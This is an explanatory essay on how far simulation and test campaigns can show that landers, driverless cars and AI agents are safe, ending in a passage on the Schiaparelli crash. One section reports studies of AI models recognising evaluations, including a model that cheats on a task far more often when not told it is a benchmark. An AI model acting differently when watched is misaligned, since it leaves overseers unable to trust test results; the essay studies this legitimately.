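# Unforeseen situations in autonomous missions: the limits of simulation before deployment, and how a system should respond

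## Simulation before deployment: the basic terms

Planetary landers, driverless taxis and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) act for long stretches without a person at the controls. Their developers test them before release, largely in simulation, where a program computes what the system would do in a made-up situation and engineers check whether the outcome is acceptable. A simulator can generate only the situations its builders equipped it to generate, and some systems that passed their tests have later met situations that no test contained. This raises the questions of how far developers can trust good results in simulation and how a system should respond to a situation its tests didn't cover.

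An invented example will help define the terms. A probe is on its way to a moon where nothing has ever landed. Its designers know the moon's size and gravity and have a rough idea of its thin atmosphere, but no map of the surface is detailed enough to show a boulder. The probe will have one attempt at landing. It will open a parachute, release it 1,000 metres above the surface, and fly the rest of the way on thrusters while a laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground. The descent takes six minutes and a radio signal takes forty minutes to reach Earth, so nobody there can respond to a problem during the descent.

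### How engineers build a simulation campaign

The engineers start with models, which are sets of equations. One model computes how the probe moves under gravity, drag and thrust, another computes what its sensors would read, including errors, and another represents the air and the ground. A real simulator is similar but has more models. *Dragonfly Mission Entry and Descent Modeling and Simulation Overview* (Pensado, Winski and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator for Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that NASA plans to land on Saturn's moon Titan in the mid-2030s. It has separate models for gravity, atmosphere, winds, parachutes and the aerodynamics of each configuration of the vehicle, and it runs parts of the flight software against them. The atmosphere model uses measurements from Huygens, the European probe that landed on Titan in 2005.

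Many of the numbers in these equations are uncertain, so the engineers give each one a range and probabilities for the values within it. For a lunar lander, *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019) lists a bell curve for errors in starting position and velocity, a flat distribution for errors in starting orientation, and a range of possible masses. For the invented probe, the engineers might assume winds of 0 to 20 metres per second and ground slopes of 0 to 15 degrees. Nobody has measured a slope on this moon, so the 15-degree limit is a judgement, perhaps based on a moon that looks similar.

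A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, computes one whole descent, records the result, and repeats. The TeamIndus engineers made 5,000 such runs. Pensado and colleagues make 10,000 for each of four cases (two vehicle masses and two launch dates), a number they chose by watching the averages settle as they added runs. Because each run varies every uncertain quantity at once, the simulation tests combinations that engineers might not think to list, but it tests them at the rates the engineers assumed. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026), which reports 500 runs for each of two rocket-landing controllers, treats all the uncertain quantities as statistically independent. If steep terrain on the probe's moon also makes for gusty air, a simulator with that assumption will draw the two together too rarely.

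A simulated run passes if the probe touches down slower than 3 metres per second, tilts by less than 10 degrees and has fuel left. Engineers have to choose both these limits and the share of runs that must meet them. For Dragonfly, deceleration must stay under 12 g in every run, and the descent speed when the lander drops free must stay under 2.9 metres per second in 99% of runs. The lander has to come down inside the target area in only 95% of runs, since a landing outside it would not necessarily end the mission.

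Engineers also want simulated results to stay some distance from the limit, and they call this distance the design margin. Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues give an example in *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment*, which covers the NASA lander that reached Mars in 2018. The vehicle had to be rotating at less than 100 degrees per second when the heat shield came off, and the team wanted a margin of 15 degrees per second. In the simulations for ordinary dust conditions, 99% of runs stayed below 90.7 degrees per second, which met the requirement but fell short of the desired margin. A thin margin can prompt a redesign, such as a larger parachute, after which engineers run the simulations again. Grover's thesis on planetary landing builds on InSight's practice to develop a general method of setting margins from Monte Carlo results.

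All of these runs together, across every case and every design revision, make up the simulation campaign.

### What "99% of runs succeeded" means

Suppose 9,900 of the probe's 10,000 simulation runs pass, a rate of 99%. InSight's engineers ran 8,001 simulations for each of four dust conditions and estimated the overall probability of a safe landing at about 99% in each.

Part of the uncertainty in such a figure comes from chance in the sampling, which statisticians handle well. With fresh random numbers, the probe's 100 failures might become 90 or 110. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard calculate how many runs are needed to support a given claim. If each simulated run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.135%, a common threshold in rocketry, that chance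 falls to 10% at *N* = 1,705. So 1,705 runs without a failure justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.135%. If one run fails, the same claim requires 2,880 runs.

The calculated failure rate applies to the simulated distribution, meaning the situations that the simulator can generate, with the probabilities it gives them. To apply the 99% to the actual moon, an engineer must also assume that the simulated distribution resembles the moon in the respects that matter for landing. No number of runs can establish this, because every run draws its situations from the simulated distribution. Hanson and Beard recommend large campaigns provided that the system and its uncertainties are modelled correctly, since "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics". The assumption is never strictly true. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*,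 a survey of 186 studies of machines under computer control, observe that no real system behaves exactly like the equations in its simulation.

The percentage also mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which Khan and colleagues call aleatoric and epistemic. Uncertainty about the wind is aleatoric because the wind varies from hour to hour. Uncertainty about the hardness of the ground at the landing site is epistemic because the hardness has one value, which the designers don't know. Suppose the probe always survives firm ground and always sinks in soft ground, and the engineers gave soft ground a probability of 1%. The campaign returns a success rate of 99%. But the ground at the site already determines whether the real probe will land safely or sink, so the 99% reflects how confident the engineers were about the soil. Hanson and Beard deal with a version of this problem by simulating a deliberately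 sluggish rocket and a deliberately lively one as separate cases, because a success rate averaged over all possible rockets could be much higher than the rate for the rocket on the pad.

InSight's landing shows that a flight can differ from predictions even when it succeeds. The lander touched down safely, but about 35 seconds early and more than 10 kilometres from the centre of the predicted area. Its peak deceleration, a little over 8 g, slightly exceeded the predicted maximum but stayed well below the design limit of 13 g. Air thinner than the model assumed could explain the early landing but not the higher deceleration, and the lander carried no instruments that could have identified the cause. This is decent evidence for generous margins and a reason not to treat the ends of a predicted range as exact limits.

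### Scenarios and the operational design domain

A scenario is a description of a situation and how it unfolds, specific enough for engineers to simulate or test it. Researchers on automated driving have the most developed vocabulary for scenarios. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) sets out three levels of detail. "The probe lands on a slope in wind" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges and probabilities for the wind and slope. A concrete scenario gives each a single value, such as a wind of 12 metres per second and a slope of 9 degrees. A Monte Carlo run draws one concrete scenario from a logical scenario.

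*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes a car's encounters with pedestrians and cyclists using five numbers, including a car speed of 20 to 50 kilometres per hour and a walking or cycling speed of 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. Engineers can then measure how many of the possible combinations of these values they have tested, but the combinations don't include a pedestrian standing still in the lane, because the minimum walking speed is above zero.

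The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the standard definition from the vehicle engineers' body SAE, which covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and road type. For the probe, the domain might be daylight, wind up to 20 metres per second and slopes up to 15 degrees. It differs from the simulated distribution, which is what the designers' tests sample, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly when the same numbers appear in both. A landing site can satisfy every condition on the probe's list and still have some property that the simulator lacks.

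Carmakers can check their simulators against real driving. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, test-track and real-world testing, and a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. By contrast, Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* that engineers cannot fully test a Mars landing the way the spacecraft will fly it, so they must rely more on simulation.

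### Why the machine has to respond first

When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its signals took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021), so the rover had to carry all its landing commands with it. The invented probe will have landed or crashed more than half an hour before its first report of the descent reaches Earth.

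A person may be unable to respond to a failure in time even when the system is nearby. In a draft handbook, NASA (2012) defines "time to criticality" as the time it takes for a failure's effects to irrevocably compromise an objective. If that is shorter than the time a person needs to notice, decide and get a command through, the machine has to respond first. A driverless car has almost no signal delay, but it has only a second or two to respond when a child runs into the road. An AI agent can delete a folder before its supervisor has finished reading the previous line of its log.

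Fault protection means onboard functions that detect a problem and respond to it without waiting for people. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), guidance from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reserves it for cases where controllers on Earth cannot practically respond, or where something must happen within two weeks. The response is often a fallback, a simple action prepared in advance for when the system cannot continue normally. Safe mode in spacecraft and the minimal risk condition in automated cars both amount to stopping in a stable state, but the probe cannot stop 400 metres above the surface. For critical events such as entering orbit, the NASA guidance puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, and a landing calls for the same priority. If the altimeter fails, the probe's fallback might be to finish the descent using its accelerometers and a timer.

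The same guidance usually does not require fault protection to cover design errors, because leaving them out keeps development simpler. But when a probe meets terrain its designers did not anticipate, every part may be working as built, so fault protection that looks for broken parts may find nothing wrong.

### Three gaps in a campaign

A campaign can lack the situation that the probe will meet in three different ways.

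A simulation campaign may lack a run that the engineers could have made, and more computing helps fill this kind of gap. Suppose a probe tips over only when the wind is in the strongest tenth of its simulated values, the slope is in the steepest hundredth and one particular thruster is in the weakest hundredth. If these values are drawn independently, an average of one run in 100,000 will have all three. A campaign of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing this combination, whereas a campaign of a million runs will contain it about ten times.

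A simulation may lack a value because the value lies outside the chosen range. For example, the ground under the probe slopes by 22 degrees, but the simulator's slopes stop at 15. No number of draws from that range will produce a slope of 22 degrees. A bell curve has no hard limit, but a value at least six standard deviations above the average turns up only about once in a billion draws, so a campaign is very unlikely to include one. Once somebody suspects the problem, they can easily fix it by changing one number and running the campaign again. However, wider ranges make more runs fail and push the designers towards heavier legs and more fuel.

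A simulator may also lack a mechanism. Suppose a lander is descending to a moon covered in fine dust. At 40 metres its thrusters blow the dust into a cloud. The altimeter's laser reflects off the cloud, so the altimeter reads 2 metres and the software shuts the engines down. The simulator models the ground as a clean, solid surface that returns the laser pulse. It has no dust parameter, so widening the ranges for wind and slope would not produce the cloud; somebody has to think of dust and write a model of it.

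If the real site has such dust with probability *q*, the probe always crashes there, and the simulator is right about everything else, the probe's real chance of landing is (1 − *q*) × 0.99. That is about 79% when *q* is 20%. A campaign a hundred times larger would estimate the 0.99 to one more decimal place but would not improve the estimate of *q*, because none of the runs depend on *q*. The same calculation applies to slopes steeper than 15 degrees.

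Leaving a mechanism out can be a reasonable choice. Pensado and colleagues omit the friction of Titan's air along the entry vehicle's skin because its effect on the spin was negligible in preliminary studies, and *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* assumes a non-rotating Earth. In both cases, someone identified the effect and decided to omit it. The line between a missing mechanism and an out-of-range value also depends on how the engineers wrote the simulator. If they had let the altimeter occasionally return a wild reading without modeling a cause, some runs would have resembled the dust cloud case even if nobody had thought of dust.

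Testing an AI agent before release resembles such a campaign. Developers place the agent in a sealed-off computer environment with imitation files, websites and users, set it many tasks, repeat them with variations, and count how many it completes acceptably. The percentage describes those tasks in that environment, much as the probe's 99% describes simulated descents. Developers mostly lack an equivalent of the wind range, because nobody can put lower and upper limits on what users will ask for. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, notes that trust in traditional systems rests partly on engineers having determined their operating limits, while AI systems learn their behaviour from data and no designer specifies it in full. Even after an agent fails, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the failure came from an untried combination or from something the test environment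 could never have produced.

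## What scenario coverage measures, and what testing says about the untested

Developers usually describe how much they have tested by scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of scenarios, or of their combinations, that the tests include. A team that has tested 95 of the 100 situations on its list has 95% coverage, even if the list leaves out half of what happens on real roads.

### Coverage measures

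Some measures count whole scenarios. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict, such as running off the road or turning across another car's path, taken from a large American study of human drivers. People watched clips of about ten seconds from a vehicle's front camera and marked which conflicts each clip contained. The team then trained models to do this more cheaply. A developer can use the results to see which conflicts its driving data lack. A clip of something outside the list would be marked as containing none of the 95 conflicts, so it would not change the coverage figure.

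Situation coverage counts starting conditions. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) defines a situation as the configuration just before a simulation begins. The simulated car meets one other vehicle at a T-junction, in one of 12 arrangements of starting points and destinations. Eight environmental conditions, such as road friction and fog density, each have six possible levels. Together, these give about 20 million possible situations. The program counts how often it has used each level and favours the least used.

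Parameter coverage measures the tested values of each quantity separately. For the invented moon probe, engineers could split the wind range of 0 to 20 metres per second into ten bins and report that the tests had reached all ten. This assumes that the probe behaves the same way throughout each bin. Birkemeyer and Schaefer report in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* that this assumption failed when they checked it on driver-assistance software, where values drawn at random from the whole range made better tests than bins that experts had chosen.

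Combination coverage counts values that occur together in a test. Its most common form, pair coverage, requires every pair of values from two different factors to appear together in at least one test.

A higher coverage score doesn't always mean better tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre stretch of road, some moving at random and others choosing when to step in front of the car. When there were only a few pedestrians, the ones that chose when to step out produced lower situation coverage. They created a near-collision sooner, which made theirs the tests engineers would most want to see, but each test ended at that point, so the simulation passed through fewer situations.

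### Twenty factors with five values each

Suppose an engineer describes a road junction by 20 factors, such as rainfall, daylight and the speed of an oncoming car, and allows each factor five values. That gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator that ran one combination every second would need about three million years to finish.

Covering every pair of values takes only a few dozen tests. The 20 factors form 190 pairs, and the values in each pair can combine in 25 ways, so there are 4,750 pairings to cover. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 pairings. Dividing 4,750 by 190 gives a minimum of 25 tests, and the real number is somewhat higher because some pairings have to repeat.

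The method works well for faults that depend on one or two factors. The probe's fault depended on three, since it tipped over only in strong wind, on a steep slope and with a weak thruster. Twenty factors with five values each have 142,500 three-way combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 57,000 of them, or 40%. A suite of that size can therefore cover every pair and still miss most three-way combinations.

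Birkemeyer and Schaefer tried pair coverage on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their description of motorway driving had 197 features and allowed 152 trillion scenarios, yet a suite with pair coverage needed only 80. They made 62 faulty versions of the controller, each with one deliberate error, and counted how many the suite exposed. Suites of 80 random scenarios exposed about as many on average, though their results varied more from suite to suite. Tahir and Alexander likewise found that random and coverage-guided tests triggered about the same number of deliberate faults, but that the guided tests revealed more about where the car was weak.

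On this evidence, coverage makes testing more consistent and easier to interpret, but doesn't necessarily help find more faults. In both experiments the researchers planted the faults themselves, so the results don't measure how well a test suite exposes a fault that nobody imagined.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with cars that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. As Birkemeyer and Schaefer explain, the standard calls a scenario hazardous if some condition in it triggers a weakness in the system and leads to behaviour that could hurt someone. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and by whether the developers know about them, which gives four areas. The same division works for the moon probe:

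| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Firm, level ground and a light wind | A 22-degree slope, once an engineer has asked about it |
| Unknown | A weak magnetic field that affects nothing on board | Dust that misleads the altimeter, if nobody has thought of it |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. Once they discover a scenario, it becomes known, and they can remove the hazard by redesigning the system or narrowing the operational design domain to exclude the scenario. The classification holds for one version of the system, since a software update can make a harmless scenario hazardous.

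The division is useful because it includes unknown hazards in the plan, but it provides no way to measure them. A team can count the known hazards it has removed, but it can't calculate how many hazards remain because nobody knows the total.

The standard requires test scenarios that sufficiently cover what could happen in the operational design domain and that help minimise the hazardous areas. Birkemeyer and Schaefer object that it doesn't specify how to do either. They reviewed 150 articles on generating scenarios and found no method that met both requirements. Methods that covered the whole range of scenarios didn't account for the particular system's weaknesses, and methods that targeted those weaknesses left much of the range unexplored.

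### The argument from full coverage

A developer with an excellent test report might argue as follows:

1. The list of scenarios contains every kind of situation that the system will meet in use.
2. The simulator is faithful enough that a system which passes in simulation would also pass in reality.
3. The tests give each kind of scenario the weight that it has in real use.
4. The system behaves in tests as it does in use.
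5. The tests covered the whole list, and the system passed them all.
6. Therefore, the system is safe.

The test report supports only the fifth statement, so the developer needs separate evidence for the first four. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the range the tests have reached and does not give a probability of failure.

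The premise about weights is needed even when a system passes every test, because engineers cannot test every concrete scenario. In practice, full coverage means at least one test from each category, and a category such as "a pedestrian crosses at night" contains an unlimited number of concrete scenarios. The system may fail in some of the untested scenarios, and how much those failures matter depends on how often the scenarios occur.

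### Searches for unknown hazards

Coverage is measured against a list of scenarios, so it can't show whether the list is complete. Some researchers therefore search by computer for hazardous scenarios that nobody has written down. In *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024) record traffic at important places such as intersections. They represent the road layout as a graph and the recorded behaviour as distributions, for instance of speed and distance from the lane centre. An optimisation program then looks for combinations that score highly on danger and unexpectedness but are still reasonably probable. The team ran the search on an intersection and reported the unknown, unsafe scenarios it found.

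This improves on a handwritten list. Two drivers may each do something ordinary, at speeds engineers have tested many times, and still cause a crash no engineer had imagined. A search can find that crash among millions of harmless combinations, and the probability term keeps wildly improbable scenarios from filling the results.

But the search varies only the quantities in the scenario description. Suppose a cyclist rides through the intersection carrying a ladder. A program that records only speed and lane position will omit the ladder, and the optimiser can't produce one by varying those two quantities. The scenarios it finds are unknown in the sense that nobody had considered the combination, but a missing factor stays missing until a person notices it and adds it to the description, as with the dust in the probe's simulator.

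### Simulated and real failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether a simulator is faithful by running comparable scenarios on the road and in simulation, then comparing the two estimated failure rates. The difference comes from chance in the road sample, chance in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias, which more simulated runs do not change.

In the worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. They reach only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and the comparison passes. A final 50,000 runs put the simulated rate between about 2.7% and 3.0%.

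That last range is less precise than it looks, because it describes the simulator, and the road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also wide for a rate of about 3%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in real safety arguments, and that their example doesn't carry over to rare failures. A small road sample will usually contain no serious crash. If the simulator also produces none, the two will agree perfectly, even if the simulator can't represent the crash that eventually happens.

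A simulator and road tests may produce the same number of failures from different causes. If so, engineers who fix the simulated failures will leave the real ones in place.

### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

To turn test results into a failure rate, engineers need what software researchers call an operational profile: the probability of each kind of input in actual use. Zhao and colleagues write the overall probability of failure per scenario as

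θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure within one kind of scenario and Opᵢ is that kind's share of real operation. Suppose a car fails in 10% of encounters of one kind and never fails elsewhere. If that kind makes up 1% of its encounters, the car fails once in 1,000 encounters. If it makes up one in a million, the car fails once in 10 million. The coverage report would look the same in both cases.

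The same reasoning applies to repairs. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A thousand such faults together cause as many failures as one fault that surfaces every five years, so a test team could fix hundreds of them and leave the system about as reliable as before. But rare faults matter more in a fleet. If 10,000 cars run the same software continuously, a 5,000-year fault will surface about twice a year.

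Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show that neither random sampling of real driving nor dividing tests among kinds of scenario is always better. Suppose a single fault causes a failure in one real encounter in 100,000, and the developer can run 10,000 tests. Random samples of real driving have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault. Now suppose the developer instead runs 100 tests on each of 100 kinds of scenario.

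If the fault is confined to a kind of encounter that makes up one in 10,000, a tenth of those encounters fail, and 100 tests of that kind will almost certainly expose it. If the kind makes up half of all driving, only one in 50,000 of those encounters fails, and 100 tests have about a 0.2% chance of exposing the fault. If the kind isn't on the list, directed tests have no chance, whereas random samples of real driving still have the same 10% chance. Directed tests are therefore a good way to look for suspected problems, while samples of real use offer some protection against problems that nobody suspects.

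The profile is hard to know because it changes with new roads, roadworks and seasons. When a fleet moves to another city, its old statistics may not apply.

### AI models that recognise tests

Testing relies on the premise that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. For a spacecraft or a car, this premise can fail mostly because of things like worn parts and later software. An AI agent can also behave differently because its model recognises signs of a test.

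The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

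A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does act. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

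Other figures use different measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. These percentages can't be compared with one another, but they make it hard to maintain that recognition of tests is unusual or confined to one developer's models.

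Experiments that change what a model knows about its test are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment, but with a drop that large, a developer who had only the lower figure would badly underestimate how often the model cheats when it isn't told about the benchmark.

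Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from actual use, where the agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Giving the correct objective and giving an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

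The two results may be compatible. The sentence peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so the model had a clue to the test's purpose as well as notice that it was being tested. If that explains the results, a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than its knowledge that it is in a test. Either way, developers have to compare tests with actual use, because they can't assume that test scores are always too flattering. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the difference.

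### What a record without failures supports

Even if a developer could defend all four premises, a finite number of passes would not rule out a small failure rate. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on that rate.

The formula behind Hanson and Beard's run counts, (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure when the failure rate is *p*. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

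The rule shows why testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To support that figure, a developer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one machine. The rule is little help for missions that happen once, because a single successful landing supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below 95%.

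In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than ordinary American traffic, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety before release by test driving alone, and many later papers cite the calculation as a reason to test by scenario.

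Fleets have since driven distances on that scale. By the end of September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo alone had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver. Even if no one had died in a crash over that distance, the upper limit under the rule of three would have been 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over twice the human rate in the calculation. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so the same mileage supports much firmer conclusions about them. The argument that fleets cannot drive enough miles no longer holds for injuries, and it is weakening for deaths.

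The miles are still limited evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual calculations assume a constant failure rate and independent miles, but the software and the environment keep changing. Miles driven with last year's software don't automatically count as evidence for this year's. Encounters may also share a cause, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many robotaxis facing dark traffic lights at once. A million ordinary encounters beforehand would have revealed little about that evening. A fleet also collects these miles among the public, so much of the evidence arrives after the decision to release.

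### The share of events nobody has seen yet

The rule of three concerns failures. A related method, the Good-Turing estimate, estimates what share of future events will be of kinds that haven't appeared before. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a fleet logs 100,000 encounters and sorts them into kinds. Some kinds appear thousands of times, while 200 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate for the share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of encounters:

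200 / 100,000 = 0.2%

This works because the next encounter on the road is much like one picked at random from the log, provided that it comes from the same source. The picked encounter is of a kind missing from the other 99,999 only if it is one of the 200 that appear once, and the chance of that is 0.2%. The next encounter has nearly the same chance of being of a kind missing from the log, so the fleet should expect about 2,000 such encounters in the next million.

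Developers could make more use of this estimate of what a log lacks, but it depends on how they sort the encounters. A log with one category for animals on the road will have fewer kinds that appear once than a log that separates deer, dogs and escaped horses, so its estimate will be lower. Somebody also has to notice that an event is new. If the software files the cyclist with the ladder under "cyclist", the encounter adds nothing to the count.

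Above all, the encounters must come from real operation. If engineers apply the method to a simulator's log, then after enough runs every kind of event the simulator can generate will have appeared at least twice. Because no kind will have appeared exactly once, the estimated share of unseen events will be zero. That estimate is correct for the next simulated run but does not apply to the next real one.

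A suite designed for coverage gives an equally useless estimate for the opposite reason. If the engineers included each kind of scenario exactly once, the method would estimate that 100% of future encounters will be new. The counts in such a suite reflect the engineers' choices, not how often each kind of scenario occurs. The rule of three also needs trials from real operation.

Neither method estimates harm. Suppose 0.2% of future encounters are of an unseen kind. If nearly all of them are harmless, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume, the fleet can keep operating. If the car would kill someone in one of every hundred unseen encounters, it would kill someone in one of every 50,000 encounters overall. The log is consistent with both possibilities because it contains none of these encounters. If the developer counts all failures together, a scratched bumper and a death also weigh equally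 in the rule of three. Estimating risk from the unseen share requires an assumption about severity, which is one reason some engineers add a margin for unknown risks to the ones they have calculated.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million requests will probably not appear during testing but will probably occur hundreds of times after release.

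*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such behaviour from small tests. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so each request has some probability of producing a particular bad answer, even if the model answers it well in a single test. The researchers estimate that probability for every request in the test set, even when it is extremely small. The highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they can use statistical methods for extreme values to extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the set to a much larger number of requests.

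This gives more information than a count of failures. If a thousand requests each get a good answer, the rule of three can only bound the failure rate at 0.3%. But the probabilities behind those answers may show that some requests came much closer than others to producing a bad one. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power, and found they could predict risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

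The forecast assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as the requests in the test. This is reasonable when a developer samples from an existing product's traffic and the next model will serve the same users in the same way. It fails if the new model attracts different users, if it gains access to new tools, or if attackers study it and adapt their requests. The forecast also assumes that the pattern among the highest probabilities continues beyond the range of the test, and a small cluster of unusual requests could break that pattern. Researchers have to name a behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so the method can't identify behaviours they haven't thought of.

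## How a situation falls outside the simulation: two landers and a helicopter

The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016, the Japanese lander HAKUTO-R crashed on the Moon in 2023, and NASA's helicopter Ingenuity broke its rotor blades on Mars in 2024. Each met conditions that its designers had not prepared it for. All three sent back enough data for engineers to work out what had probably happened, though with less certainty for the helicopter. The engineers' findings also help to settle whether a larger simulation campaign would have caught the problem.

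### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a rover mission then planned for 2020. The lander had about six minutes to slow down, using a heat shield, then a parachute and finally thrusters. On 19 October 2016 it hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second. ESA's inspector general chaired an inquiry, whose findings appear in Tolker-Nielsen's *EXOMARS 2016* (2017).

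During the descent, Schiaparelli tracked its attitude (its orientation in space) with gyroscopes, which measure how fast a body is turning. The software integrated these rates, which means it multiplied each one by the time it lasted and added up the results. With this method, a wrong rate leaves an error in the calculated attitude long after the rate returns to normal.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, within the range the engineers had predicted. As it filled, it made the lander swing about 2.5 times a second, and at one point the lander turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit flagged the reading as saturated. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

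How much harm this did depended on how long the flag lasted. If the highest measurable rate was 200 degrees per second, to take a round number, the software would add 200 × 0.015 = 3 degrees of rotation in the 15 milliseconds that the engineers believed the flag would last. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, which at that rate takes about 0.8 seconds. A lander swinging 2.5 times a second makes two full swings in that time and ends up roughly where it started, but the software calculated that it was hanging almost upside down.

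The swinging soon died away, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute. Just under a minute after the parachute opened, the radar altimeter came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The radar measures along the lander's own axis, so the software had to convert that distance into a height:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle between the axis and the vertical)

If a lander hangs straight down, the angle is zero, its cosine is 1, and a distance of 4,000 metres means an altitude of 4,000 metres. A tilt of 10 degrees reduces the calculated altitude to 3,939 metres. But the cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative. At 165 degrees it is −0.966, so the same radar reading gives an altitude of −3,864 metres, nearly four kilometres underground. No part of the software checked whether an altitude was physically possible.

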